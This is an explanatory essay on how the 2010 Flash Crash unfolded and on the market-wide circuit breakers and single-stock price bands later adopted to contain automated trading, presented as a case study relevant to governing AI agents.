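# Market rules adopted to contain high-frequency trading algorithms, and what they suggest for AI agents

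## How electronic markets work and what failed in the 2010 Flash Crash

High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading in which a firm trades for its own account, with very low delay, and holds positions only briefly. In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. HFT programs were doing a large part of the trading at the time. Over the following years, regulators and exchanges added trading halts, price bands, deliberate delays, charges on order messages, mandatory risk checks, registration of algorithms and duties to keep quoting prices.

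The record of those rules is also relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that act for a person or organisation with little supervision of each step. Trading programs already act for their owners in large numbers and faster than any person can follow. On 6 May most of them seem to have done roughly what their owners wanted, and the harm to the market came from their combined effect. This kind of collective failure is hard to prevent by inspecting any one program, which is why the market-wide rules are worth studying.

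### The order book

An electronic exchange keeps an order book, a live list of offers to buy and sell. Suppose the book for one company's shares looks like this:

| Offers to buy | Price | Offers to sell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| | $10.03 | 500 shares |
| | $10.02 | 300 shares |
| | $10.01 | 200 shares |
| 200 shares | $9.99 | |
| 400 shares | $9.98 | |
| 300 shares | $9.97 | |

Every entry is a limit order, an instruction to trade at a stated price or better. It waits in the book until someone trades against it or its sender cancels it. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately against the best offers waiting. The exchange's software fills the best-priced order first and, among orders at the same price, usually the one that arrived first. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, here two cents, is the spread. The number of shares on offer at or near those prices is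 the depth. Liquidity is a broader term for how much people can trade quickly without moving the price far.

Now someone sends a market order to sell 700 shares. It takes the 200 at $9.99, the 400 at $9.98 and 100 of those at $9.97, for an average of about $9.98. The seller gets roughly a cent a share less than the best price because buyers wanted only 200 shares at $9.99, and the spread widens to four cents. If the buyers at $9.98 and $9.97 had cancelled a moment earlier and the next offer to buy was at $9.50, the same order would have sold 500 shares at $9.50, and the price would have fallen about 5% without any news about the company.

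Most of the waiting orders in a busy book come from market makers, traders who post offers to both buy and sell and earn the spread. A market maker who buys at $9.99 and sells at $10.01 makes two cents a share if the price doesn't move in between. Market makers therefore dislike holding large positions, and they dislike even more trading with someone who knows sooner where the price is going. If news lifts the share's value to $10.05 and a faster trader buys the 200 shares at $10.01 before the market maker can cancel, the market maker loses $8. This kind of loss is called adverse selection. When the faster trader's only advantage is a fraction of a second, the practice is called latency arbitrage, or "sniping" of out-of-date quotes. Market makers protect themselves by quoting wider spreads, quoting fewer shares, or getting faster.

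HFT firms both quote and snipe, often within the same second. No US law defines them, and the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* notes that neither main US market regulator has settled on a definition. It also cites estimates that HFT makes up roughly 55% of US share trading.

Those two regulators are the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the markets for shares and other securities, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share index). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the brokerage industry's own regulator and works under the SEC. Regulation NMS, an SEC rulebook from 2005, links the many US stock exchanges by broadly stopping each one from filling an order at a worse price than another is displaying. The European Union's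 counterpart is MiFID II, a financial markets directive that took effect in January 2018 and includes rules on algorithmic trading.

### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

SEC and CFTC staff investigated the crash for almost five months and published a joint report, whose summary appears, lightly edited, in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). On the day of the crash, investors feared a Greek default, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Buy orders had also dwindled for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades on a single electronic exchange run by CME Group. The contract's value is $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day. The buy orders waiting in its order book had been worth nearly $6 billion that morning, and by then were worth $2.65 billion.

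Little of this showed at the top of the book. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech about the investigation, SEC official Berman (2010) explained that depth within about a tenth of a percent of the current price stayed stable through most of the afternoon and that spreads stayed very tight even during the rapid fall. Across the full book, however, waiting buy orders fell from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to below 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 by 2:40.

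At 2:32 a mutual fund company, named in press reports as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no price limit and no minimum time. The sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

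HFT firms were among the first buyers, and together they built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Other buyers included arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and simultaneously sold either the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share. Their trades carried the selling pressure from the futures market into the stock market.

Between 2:41 and 2:44, the HFT firms sold about 2,000 of their contracts, and the E-mini fell by about 3%. Their total trading in those minutes was nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the market's volume. The fund's program based its selling pace on trading volume, so it sold faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. Then, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, HFT firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The investigators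 called this a "hot-potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7% in those seconds, and by 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, under 1% of the morning's depth.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. It was triggered when a cascade of stop orders would have carried the price outside a preset range of six index points. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price has fallen to a set level, so one sale can lower the price enough to trigger another. Traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but nothing could trade until an auction set a new opening price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then climbed. The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51.

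Individual shares had their worst minutes after the futures had begun to recover. Many stock-trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and the fall in the index triggered those stops. Procter & Gamble, one of the largest US companies, was down 23% in one minute and as much as 36% in the next. Accenture fell from nearly $40 to one cent and recovered within seconds, according to IT Brew. Such prices were possible because market orders reached placeholder quotes that nobody had meant to trade on. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at least 60% away from that price, and the exchanges and FINRA cancelled them that evening. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its earlier level.

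### What the HFT firms did

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, is the most detailed study of the futures side. Several of them had worked for the CFTC and so had access to its records. They used every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May 2010, with the account on each side, and sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if, over the three calm days before the crash, it traded at least 10 contracts on one of the days, ended its days with a net position averaging no more than 5% of its volume, and kept a similar measure of its minute-by-minute position within 0.5% of volume. The paper calls the 16 most active intermediaries "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, somewhat under 200 on a typical day, "Market Makers". Over those three days, the 16 accounted for 34% of all volume.

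The 16 high-frequency traders and the Market Makers could hold only a small part of a 75,000-contract sale. The 16 together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. No E-mini trader was required to quote prices or to hold a larger position.

To see whether behaviour changed in the crash, the researchers related each group's trades to price movements second by second:

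Δy(t) = α + φ·Δy(t−1) + δ·y(t−1) + Σ β(i)·Δp(t−i)/0.25 + ε(t), with i running from 0 to 20

In this equation, y is the number of contracts the group holds, Δy is the change in y over one second, and Δp is the change in price. Dividing Δp by 0.25 converts it to ticks, the smallest allowed price steps. A negative β(0) means that the group buys while the price falls, as a textbook market maker does. On the calm days, the estimate was about −14 contracts per tick for the Market Makers and +32 for the High Frequency Traders, who bought as the price rose and sold as it fell.

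During the fall on 6 May, the High Frequency Traders' pattern did not change in any statistically clear way. They kept to their usual practice, which included shedding contracts within minutes, so the data do not support the idea that their programs malfunctioned or suddenly switched to predatory trading. The Market Makers, by contrast, nearly stopped buying in the same second as a price drop. Kirilenko and colleagues caution that the regression cannot show who caused what, because prices and holdings influence each other. They also had no record of orders that never traded.

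### The dispute over the cause

The SEC and CFTC staff concluded that the crash began with the fund's sale. In their account, an algorithm sold into a thin market without taking price into account, and the reactions of other programs caused the rest of the crash. The staff relied on transaction records, reconstructed order books and interviews with trading firms. Compliance Week reported that the preliminary inquiry in May found no evidence for earlier suspicions of a typing error, hacking or terrorism.

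CME Group (2010) objected the day after the report came out. The fund's sale was 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 5% of the selling in the three and a half minutes before prices hit bottom. More than half of the fund's sale went through while prices were rising. Nobody else knew its total size, and sentiment had been poor for hours before it began. CME Group had an interest in showing that its market had worked well, but it also had the exchange's records, and nobody seems to dispute the figures.

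Net selling is a better measure of pressure on prices than share of volume when much of the volume consists of traders passing the same contracts back and forth. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term investors as a group sold about 30,000 contracts more than other long-term investors bought, and the fund's program alone had sold 35,000 by then. By that measure, the fund's sale was as large as the whole gap that intermediaries and arbitrageurs had to fill. Prices might still have fallen without it, since orders were disappearing from the book anyway. Berman granted that the fund's individual trades did not line up with the price moves. On this view, the sale affected prices several minutes later by changing what other participants did.

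Nanex, a firm that sells market data, went further than CME Group. Its chief executive, Eric Hunsader, called the fund's algorithm a red herring, as Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported. Nanex argued partly that the algorithm placed only orders that waited for a buyer and so could not have pushed the price down. In response, Kirilenko and colleagues cited Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the seller's trades and found that half of its sell orders were market orders. Menkveld and Yueshen suggested, as a partial explanation for the crash, that the arbitrage link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down. David Easley and colleagues pointed to a measure of one-sided order flow that had been abnormal for hours before the crash. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large deceptive sell orders that day.

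Most of these accounts are compatible. A sale of the same size had gone through before without a crash, so size alone was not enough, and a market with buy orders for 100,000 contracts could probably have absorbed the sale. The accounts differ mainly over which condition to call the cause. This difference matters less for designing rules than it might seem, because nearly all the accounts depend on the shortage of buyers.

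### Sensible for each firm, harmful in sum

At 2:41, the HFT firms together held 3,300 E-mini contracts, which lost $165,000 for every point the index fell. The E-mini was about to fall by more than 55 points, so holding the contracts would have cost the firms around $9 million. They had never meant to keep these positions, and selling was ordinary risk control. But the 2,000 contracts they sold were about twice as many as all the buy orders left in the book a few minutes later.

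The stock-trading firms had, if anything, better reasons to stop. In weeks of interviews, they told Berman's colleagues, who had expected complaints about exchange technology, about their limits on losses and positions and about not knowing whether the prices on their screens were real. Trading on wrong prices would be reckless, and correct prices might mean that something terrible had happened that they had not yet heard about. They also worried about cancelled trades. A firm that bought a collapsing share and sold something else to balance the risk would be left with only the sale if an exchange cancelled the purchase.

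Each market maker that left gave the others more reason to leave. When a share has ten market makers, a wave of selling is spread across all of them. If nine leave, the last has to absorb all of it, and the others' departure looks like evidence that they know something. Staying could have been very profitable if enough firms had stayed, since Procter & Gamble's share price rose by more than 25% in the five minutes after its low. Berman found it striking that the whole market could not come up with $25 million to buy the share at a 23% discount. But no firm could know that the others would stay, and the firms' private pauses began at different times and under different conditions.

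### HFT in calm and stressed markets

One afternoon is thin evidence about an industry, and the broader studies are kinder to it. Boehmer, Fong and Wu (2020), in *Algorithmic trading and market quality*, examined 42 stock markets from 2001 to 2011, with more than 21,000 companies in an average year. Busy markets may attract algorithms, as well as algorithms improving markets, so they looked at what happened when exchanges began to rent out space beside their own computers. That step draws in fast traders and, they argue, has little direct effect on market quality otherwise. The inference is only as good as that assumption. They measured the spread as a share of the price:

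relative spread = (best selling price − best buying price) / midpoint of the two

In the small order book above, the spread is 0.02/10.00, or 0.2% of the price. More algorithmic trading narrowed the spread, cut large investors' trading costs, and made prices harder to predict from their own recent past, which is a sign of efficiency. It also made prices more volatile over short periods, and faster reaction to news did not fully explain the increase. On the days when algorithms raised volatility, they also lowered liquidity. For small companies' shares, the benefits were smaller and the increase in volatility was larger.

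The evidence from futures markets looks similar. *High-Frequency Trading and Market Quality* (Coughlan and Orlov, 2022), by two CFTC economists, used account-level data on nine futures markets from 2012 to 2021. It found narrower spreads and smaller price impact where HFT firms had a larger share of trading. Both measures got worse when those firms traded aggressively, taking other people's offers instead of posting their own. The improvement from a larger HFT share was two to three times the size of the deterioration from aggressive trading.

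Ten-year averages reveal little about extreme price moves, though, which Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) studied directly in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*. When a single share makes an extreme move, HFT firms on average dampen it by trading against it. When several shares make extreme moves at once, the firms take more liquidity than they supply. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) dispute the finding that HFT firms dampen moves in single shares. In 74 Nasdaq shares between 2008 and 2010, they found that HFT firms made crashes lasting a second and a half significantly worse, while slower traders stabilised prices. They call the overall evidence ambiguous. The stock-market records of 6 May fit the more pessimistic view of how HFT firms behave under market-wide stress. Berman reported that 17 HFT firms did between 40 and 50% of the dollar volume, about their normal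 share, and took as much liquidity as they supplied. In the 15 minutes before 2:45 they became net sellers along with everyone else, and afterwards their activity fell considerably.

HFT liquidity is therefore real and cheap on ordinary days, and least dependable when many prices fall together.

### Four problems for the rules to solve

The crash of 6 May 2010 drew wide attention to the problem of vanishing liquidity. Liquidity vanishes when each firm cuts its own risk, and orders that would have been harmless an hour earlier then move prices by 10% or more. Trading halts and price bands are meant to give buyers time to return, and duties to quote are meant to keep some of them in the market.

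Races for speed do their harm on quiet days. Kirilenko and colleagues found that High Frequency Traders made 58% of the aggressive purchases in the last 100 E-mini contracts traded before the best selling price rose, compared with 34% at other times and only 15% once the price had moved. This pattern is consistent with sniping, although the researchers could not rule out that the firms simply forecast well. Slower market makers lose money to sniping and pass the cost on in wider spreads. Each firm then has reason to spend more on speed, but when all of them do, none gains an advantage and the money is wasted. Deliberate delays and auctions at fixed intervals are meant to remove the benefit of being a microsecond faster.

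Sending or cancelling an order costs a trader almost nothing, but the computers that process orders have limited capacity, which all traders share. On 6 May the New York Stock Exchange had record quote traffic. For more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., its public quotes in 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more, according to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010). Investigators did not think such delays were a main cause of the crash, since most firms that supplied liquidity bought faster data directly from the exchanges, but anyone relying on the public feed saw outdated prices. Charges and limits on messages give traders a reason to use less of the shared capacity.

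Faulty and manipulative programs are a different problem, because the fault lies with one firm and a check on that firm could catch it. A program may send orders its owner never intended, or its owner may intend to deceive. The fund's sell program is a borderline case, because it followed its settings exactly but the settings did not include price. A compulsory price limit might have slowed it. Rules that make firms test, register and, if necessary, switch off their programs address failures at a single firm, but they would have done much less about the HFT firms, whose programs were working properly.

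## Halting the whole market

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in every share when a share index falls by a set amount. It is meant to give buyers time to return after they have withdrawn, as they did on 6 May 2010. The United States already had such a rule that day, but the fall did not trigger it, and the exchanges later rewrote it.

### How the US rule developed

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. A presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady concluded that markets under such pressure stop anyway, because buyers run out or systems fail. It therefore concluded that exchanges do better to plan their halts in advance. In the 2010 crash, trading firms paused without coordination, which fits this argument. When a halt stops all firms together, no firm risks being the last buyer left.

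The exchanges adopted their first circuit breaker in 1988 and have changed its thresholds repeatedly, as the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes. These are the main versions:

| In force from | Fall since the previous close | Halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | Dow, 250 points (then about 12%) | 1 hour |
| | Dow, 400 points (about 19%) | 2 hours |
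| 1997 | Dow, 350 points (about 5.4%) | 30 minutes |
| | Dow, 550 points (about 8.5%) | 1 hour, or the rest of the day if late |
| 1998 | Dow, 10% | up to 1 hour; no halt after 2:30 p.m. |
| | Dow, 20% | up to 2 hours, or the rest of the day if late |
| | Dow, 30% | rest of the day |
| 2013 | S&P 500, 7% | 15 minutes; no halt from 3:25 p.m. |
| | S&P 500, 13% | 15 minutes; no halt from 3:25 p.m. |
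| | S&P 500, 20% | rest of the day, whatever the time |

The thresholds were set in points, so they became smaller in percentage terms as the Dow rose. This caused trouble at their first real test, on 27 October 1997, when a fall of 350 points, only 4.5%, stopped trading at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed half an hour later, and the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, reaching the second threshold and closing the market for the day. SEC staff found little sign that liquidity had run short, and pointed out that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Many in the industry suspected that the prospect of an early close had added to the selling.

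The exchanges then adopted much wider thresholds, which proved too wide for the crash of 6 May 2010. At its low that day, the Dow was about 9% below its previous close, short of the 10% needed for a halt. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 each afternoon and the fund's sale began at 2:32. The same fall would probably trigger a 15-minute halt under the present rule, and a halt of that length would have covered the period when Accenture traded at one cent.

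Once a second, a central data feed compares the S&P 500 with the three thresholds. When the index crosses one, the feed sends out a signal, each exchange stops trading in the shares it lists, and the options markets follow. Trading resumes through an auction, in which the exchange collects orders and fills them at a single price. In March 2020, CME Group's staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped the futures market by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded during those delays.

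### What a halt is good for

A pause can help when prices have fallen because there were too few buyers. It gives investors who weren't watching the market time to look at the prices, decide that shares are cheap and send in orders. Firms that doubt their data can check it. A pause also gives investors who bought shares with borrowed money some time to meet margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more cash when the shares fall. If the cash doesn't arrive, the lender sells the shares, which pushes the price down further and sets off more margin calls.

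Halts may also prevent a kind of run. In the model of *Circuit breakers and market runs*, investors who fear having to sell later in a worse market sell now instead. If the feared shock never comes, this early selling was wasteful, and a halt that blocked it would have helped. But a regulator may be unable to tell these sales from those of people who need the money today. A halt harms those people because they can neither raise cash nor reduce a risk they can no longer bear.

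A halt is also of little use when prices are falling because bad news has made shares worth less, since it only delays the adjustment. Most theoretical models therefore imply that trading should not be stopped, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, although in some cases limits on prices leave society better off. A rule based only on the index will stop trading after a 7% fall whether buyers are missing or the economy has worsened.

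### The magnet effect

Traders have long suspected that prices accelerate towards a halt threshold once they get close, a pattern they call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) presents a model in which this happens even though nobody has secret information or tries to manipulate the price.

Two groups of investors, optimists and pessimists, trade one share for a day. At the end of the day, the share pays out an amount that depends on the news that has arrived by then. The optimists expect a higher payout, so they borrow from the pessimists to invest more than their entire wealth in the share. If the price falls by a set fraction, 5% in the main example, the market closes for the rest of the day.

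While the market is open, the optimists can manage their debt by selling a little after every piece of bad news. Once trading stops they can't, and further bad news could leave them owing more than they own. Investors in the model never accept any risk of ending up with nothing, so the optimists must pay off all their loans before the halt. To do that they have to sell shares to the pessimists, the only possible buyers, who will hold the shares only at a price that seems right to them.

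Let P(A) and P(B) be the prices that would hold if there were only optimists or only pessimists, and w(A) and w(B) the two groups' shares of total wealth. Then:

price without a circuit breaker = 1 / [w(A)/P(A) + w(B)/P(B)]

price at the moment of closure = the lower of P(A) and P(B)

Suppose optimists, who value a share at $100, own three quarters of the wealth, and pessimists, who value it at $98.50, own the rest. Without a circuit breaker, the price is about $99.62. If a circuit breaker is about to close the market, the price on the same news is $98.50, or 1.1% less. The price therefore falls by this extra amount as it approaches the threshold. Everyone can foresee this, so the optimists start to sell before the price reaches the threshold, and each piece of bad news moves the price further than it would without a circuit breaker.

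In Chen and colleagues' main example, with a quarter of the day gone, volatility at the threshold is about 6% a day, compared with roughly 3% without the circuit breaker. The price also becomes more likely to reach the threshold within the next 10, 30 or 90 minutes than it would be without the circuit breaker. Regulators who set a threshold by counting how often prices fell that far in the past will therefore underestimate how often it will stop trading. Daily price swings above 6.5% become rarer, but swings between 4.5% and 6.5% become more common.

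Everyone in the model understands the rule. It is sensible for a borrower who expects to be locked in to sell early, but doing so brings the closure nearer for everyone else. This is the same type of collective failure that the rule is supposed to prevent.

The model leaves out one way a halt could help, which is by bringing back missing buyers, because its market works perfectly without a circuit breaker. Its closure also lasts until the end of the day, whereas the usual US halt lasts 15 minutes, so the effect of a real halt is probably a good deal weaker. When the model's market closes with only a quarter of the day left, volatility peaks at 4.5% instead of 6%, and the rule lowers the price by at most 0.3% instead of 1.2%. The result also depends on how bad the news can get during the closure. In a variant that caps the possible loss, optimists can keep some of their loans. The magnet effect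 still appears in that variant when optimists own 30% or 60% of the wealth, but when they own 90%, the circuit breaker raises prices and lowers volatility.

The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), tests the predictions on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises. The rise in volatility accelerated close to the threshold. The paper also concludes that a circuit breaker can leave investors as a whole better or worse off. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes the test for general readers.

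All of this agrees with the model, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The market gets close to a 7% fall only when the news is very bad, and very bad news raises volatility and volume by itself. The acceleration near the threshold is harder to explain by bad news alone, but the S&P 500 has come within a percentage point of a halt on very few days, all in March 2020.

### China, January 2016

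China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a year of violent price swings. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes. A 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index crossed the first threshold, then crossed the second seven minutes after trading resumed. It crossed both again on 7 January, in a session that lasted half an hour, including the halt. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

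The design strongly encouraged a magnet effect, because after the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew that a further fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next morning. The US rule of 1997 had the same flaw. Its two thresholds were close together, the second closed the market for the day, and the Dow also fell quickly from one to the other. Under the present US rule, the first two thresholds are six percentage points apart, and the second triggers only another 15-minute pause.

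China's thresholds were also tight for such a volatile market. Hui Chen, who helped develop the magnet-effect model, told Vereckey that a market more volatile than the American one needs wider thresholds, because otherwise ordinary bad news will keep halting trading. Nobody knows how far Chinese shares would have fallen on those two days without the rule. But a circuit breaker that ends trading on two of its first four days is a failure, since people presumably had reason to do most of the selling it prevented.

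### The United States, March 2020

The revised US rule first stopped trading during the market falls at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when it was triggered four times in ten days. Falls this large are rare. Since 1962, the S&P 500 has been 7% or more below its previous close at some point on only 16 days.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the 7% fall | Lowest point of the day | Close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
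| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The exchanges and FINRA reviewed these halts at the SEC's request, with advisers from firms including BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Virtu. Their MWCB Working Group concluded that the rule had calmed the market and done no harm. The halts did go well mechanically. More than 9,000 securities stopped on time, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The opening and reopening auctions together had about the same volume as ordinary opening auctions in January, so buyers and sellers had not left the market.

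The evidence that the halts calmed prices is weaker. The group measured how far the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices moved each second, and found that these movements shrank soon after trading resumed. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, and the group describes the first 15 minutes of the day as often the most volatile. Prices might have settled by mid-morning even without a halt.

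The group also rejected the magnet effect, which a committee advising the SEC had raised in 2016, with China in mind, when the committee proposed returning to a 10% threshold. The group pointed out that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. On all four halt days the index kept falling after the halt, which suggested to the group that prices were heading for some level other than the threshold. This argument is inconclusive. A magnet effect makes prices more likely to reach the threshold, and to reach it sooner, but doesn't force them to, so two near misses are compatible with it. Further falls after the halt show that the news was bad, but we can't infer much from them about how fast the market covered the last half a percent before the threshold. On 16 March there was no approach to observe, because the index was already down 7%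 one second after the opening. Futures had already fallen to their overnight limit before the three morning halts. The only halt day on which shares fell towards the threshold over a couple of hours of normal trading was 18 March.

Researchers have used finer data to study the minutes around the halts. A 2022 study of individual trades and quotes by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. Afterwards returns stabilised and selling pressure eased, although spreads widened, as Investment Executive reported. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also found wider spreads, along with higher volatility, immediately after trading resumed. But the study's overall conclusion is favourable. Trading volume also rose, particularly purchases of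 the shares that had fallen most, the kind of buying that supporters of halts hope for.

The trade group has an obvious interest in its conclusion, but its finding about the minutes before a halt is more direct evidence on March 2020 than the working group's argument. The finding is also partly consistent with the E-mini results. If buyers hold back along with sellers, market depth shrinks and small orders move the price further, so volatility can rise near the threshold without a rush to sell. The increase in E-mini trading volume is harder to explain if traders were holding back.

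Chen saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the S&P 500 approached the halt threshold in March 2020, and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Chen wants regulators to consider direct evidence of disorderly trading as well as the price. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann propose something similar in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*. In their theoretical model, a halt threshold based on volatility attracts the price less than one based on price does.

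### South Korea, 2026

South Korea has recently used its circuit breaker far more often than the United States ever has. When the KOSPI share index has been down more than 8% for a minute, trading stops for 20 minutes and a 10-minute auction follows. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), a 15% fall has the same effect and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The halt of 26 June 2026 was the fifth of the year and the eleventh ever, according to Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026). More followed in July, including halts on the 28th and 29th. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported the one on the 29th. On 15 October the exchange stopped both the KOSPI and the smaller KOSDAQ market, according to Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers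 Halt Trading* (2026).

Price movements after the halts varied. On 4 March shares kept falling and lost 12% over the day (MoneyWeek, *Stock market circuit breaker*, 2026). On 9 March the decline eased after the halt, and by mid-afternoon the index was down 6.5% (Financial News, 2026). On 23 June selling resumed as soon as the market reopened and took the fall to nearly 10% (DSIJ, *KOSPI Trading Halted for 20 Minutes*, 2026). On 26 June the index was still down 8.4% more than an hour after trading resumed.

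Korea also has a milder rule, the "sidecar", which temporarily restricts program trading when futures prices move suddenly. Financial News reported that a sidecar took effect at about 11:18 a.m. on 26 June and the full halt followed 52 minutes later. Restricting the programs was evidently not enough to prevent the halt, which is unsurprising if the sellers had their own reasons to sell. Press reports attributed the various falls to conflict in the Middle East, worries about US interest rates and doubts about spending on AI.

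The market had crossed the 8% threshold six times before 2026, so halting trading there was an emergency measure. When the index can lose about 30% in a month, as it did between late June and late July, the same threshold stops trading on days of ordinary bad news. Chen warns about this situation, although economists do not yet seem to have studied whether selling sped up as the KOSPI's fall approached 8%.

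### The missing comparison market

Measuring the effect of a halt requires an estimate of how the same market would have traded that day without one. A market-wide circuit breaker leaves researchers no close comparison, because it stops all shares at once, along with the options and futures based on them. They can compare halt days with other turbulent days, or some shares with others, but no US share traded through the news of 9 March 2020 without a halt. Foreign markets trade different shares, and cryptocurrency exchanges, which have no market-wide halt, trade different assets.

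Korea's many halts could partly solve this problem. Researchers could compare days when the KOSPI fell just over 8% with days when it fell just short, since chance probably decides much of the difference. That would give a fair estimate of how the pause itself affects later prices. It would not reveal the magnet effect, because traders on the near-miss days also expected a halt and may have sold early. Measuring the effect of that expectation would require a similar market in which traders knew that no halt was coming.

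A regulator also could not easily test market-wide halts by exempting some shares at random. Investors who could not sell the halted shares would sell the exempt ones, much as arbitrageurs spread the selling from the E-mini to the stock market in 2010. The exempt shares would then fall further than they would have in a market without halts.

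## Price bands and pauses for single stocks

Only a fall in a share index triggers a market-wide halt, so a single share can collapse without triggering one. Five weeks after the Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced a circuit breaker for individual shares. From 2013 they replaced it with limit up-limit down (LULD), which keeps each share's trades inside moving price bands and pauses trading if the price gets stuck at a band.

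### The breakers of 2010

The first single-stock circuit breakers covered the companies in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, the exchange that listed it paused trading for at least five minutes, and every other exchange stopped too. Trading then resumed with an auction. The exchanges added the companies in the Russell 1000 and some funds in September 2010, and the remaining shares in June 2011.

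It mattered that all exchanges stopped trading a share together. The New York Stock Exchange already had its own mechanism, which switched a share to slower, manual trading when the price moved too far. Moise and Flaherty (2017), then economists at the SEC, explain in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that other exchanges carried on as usual, so the same share could have quite different prices on different exchanges.

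The 2010 breakers were weak because they reacted only after someone had traded at a bad price, and one mistaken trade could halt trading in a share that had nothing wrong with it. Moise, in *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*, adds that large companies' shares paused too often and that the reopening auctions worked poorly.

### How the bands work

LULD reacts to quoted prices and blocks a badly priced trade before it happens. The exchanges phased it in as a pilot between April 2013 and May 2014, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made it permanent.

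A central data processor calculates a reference price for each share, which is the plain average of the prices of eligible trades over the last five minutes. The bands lie a fixed percentage above and below it:

price bands = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The percentage depends on the share's price and on its tier. Tier 1 contains the S&P 500, the Russell 1000 and heavily traded funds, and Tier 2 contains nearly everything else. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives these values:

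| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day the percentages double, except for Tier 2 shares above $3.

Suppose a Tier 1 share has been trading at $40, as Accenture had on 6 May 2010. Its bands are $38 and $42. Buyers have offered $38 or more for 5,000 shares, and the next highest offer is $30. Someone then sends a market order to sell 9,000 shares. Without bands, the last 4,000 shares would sell at $30 or less. With bands, 5,000 shares sell and the other 4,000 remain for sale at $38, because no exchange may fill an order below the lower band.

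The share is in a "limit state" because the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, on any exchange, equals the lower band. The reference price freezes. If buyers take all 4,000 shares at $38 within 15 seconds, or the seller cancels in that time, normal trading resumes. Otherwise the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause on all exchanges and then reopens the share with an auction. The auction price becomes the new reference price, so the share can restart far below $38 if investors now think it is worth that little. The bands therefore slow a justified fall but don't prevent it. A sudden rise triggers the same process at the upper band.

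A milder condition, the "straddle state", arises when the best buying price is below the lower band but nobody is offering to sell at the band. The listing exchange may then pause trading in the share, but doesn't have to.

None of these steps requires knowing which program moved the price, or why. The bands work equally well against a typing error, a faulty algorithm and a sudden shortage of buyers.

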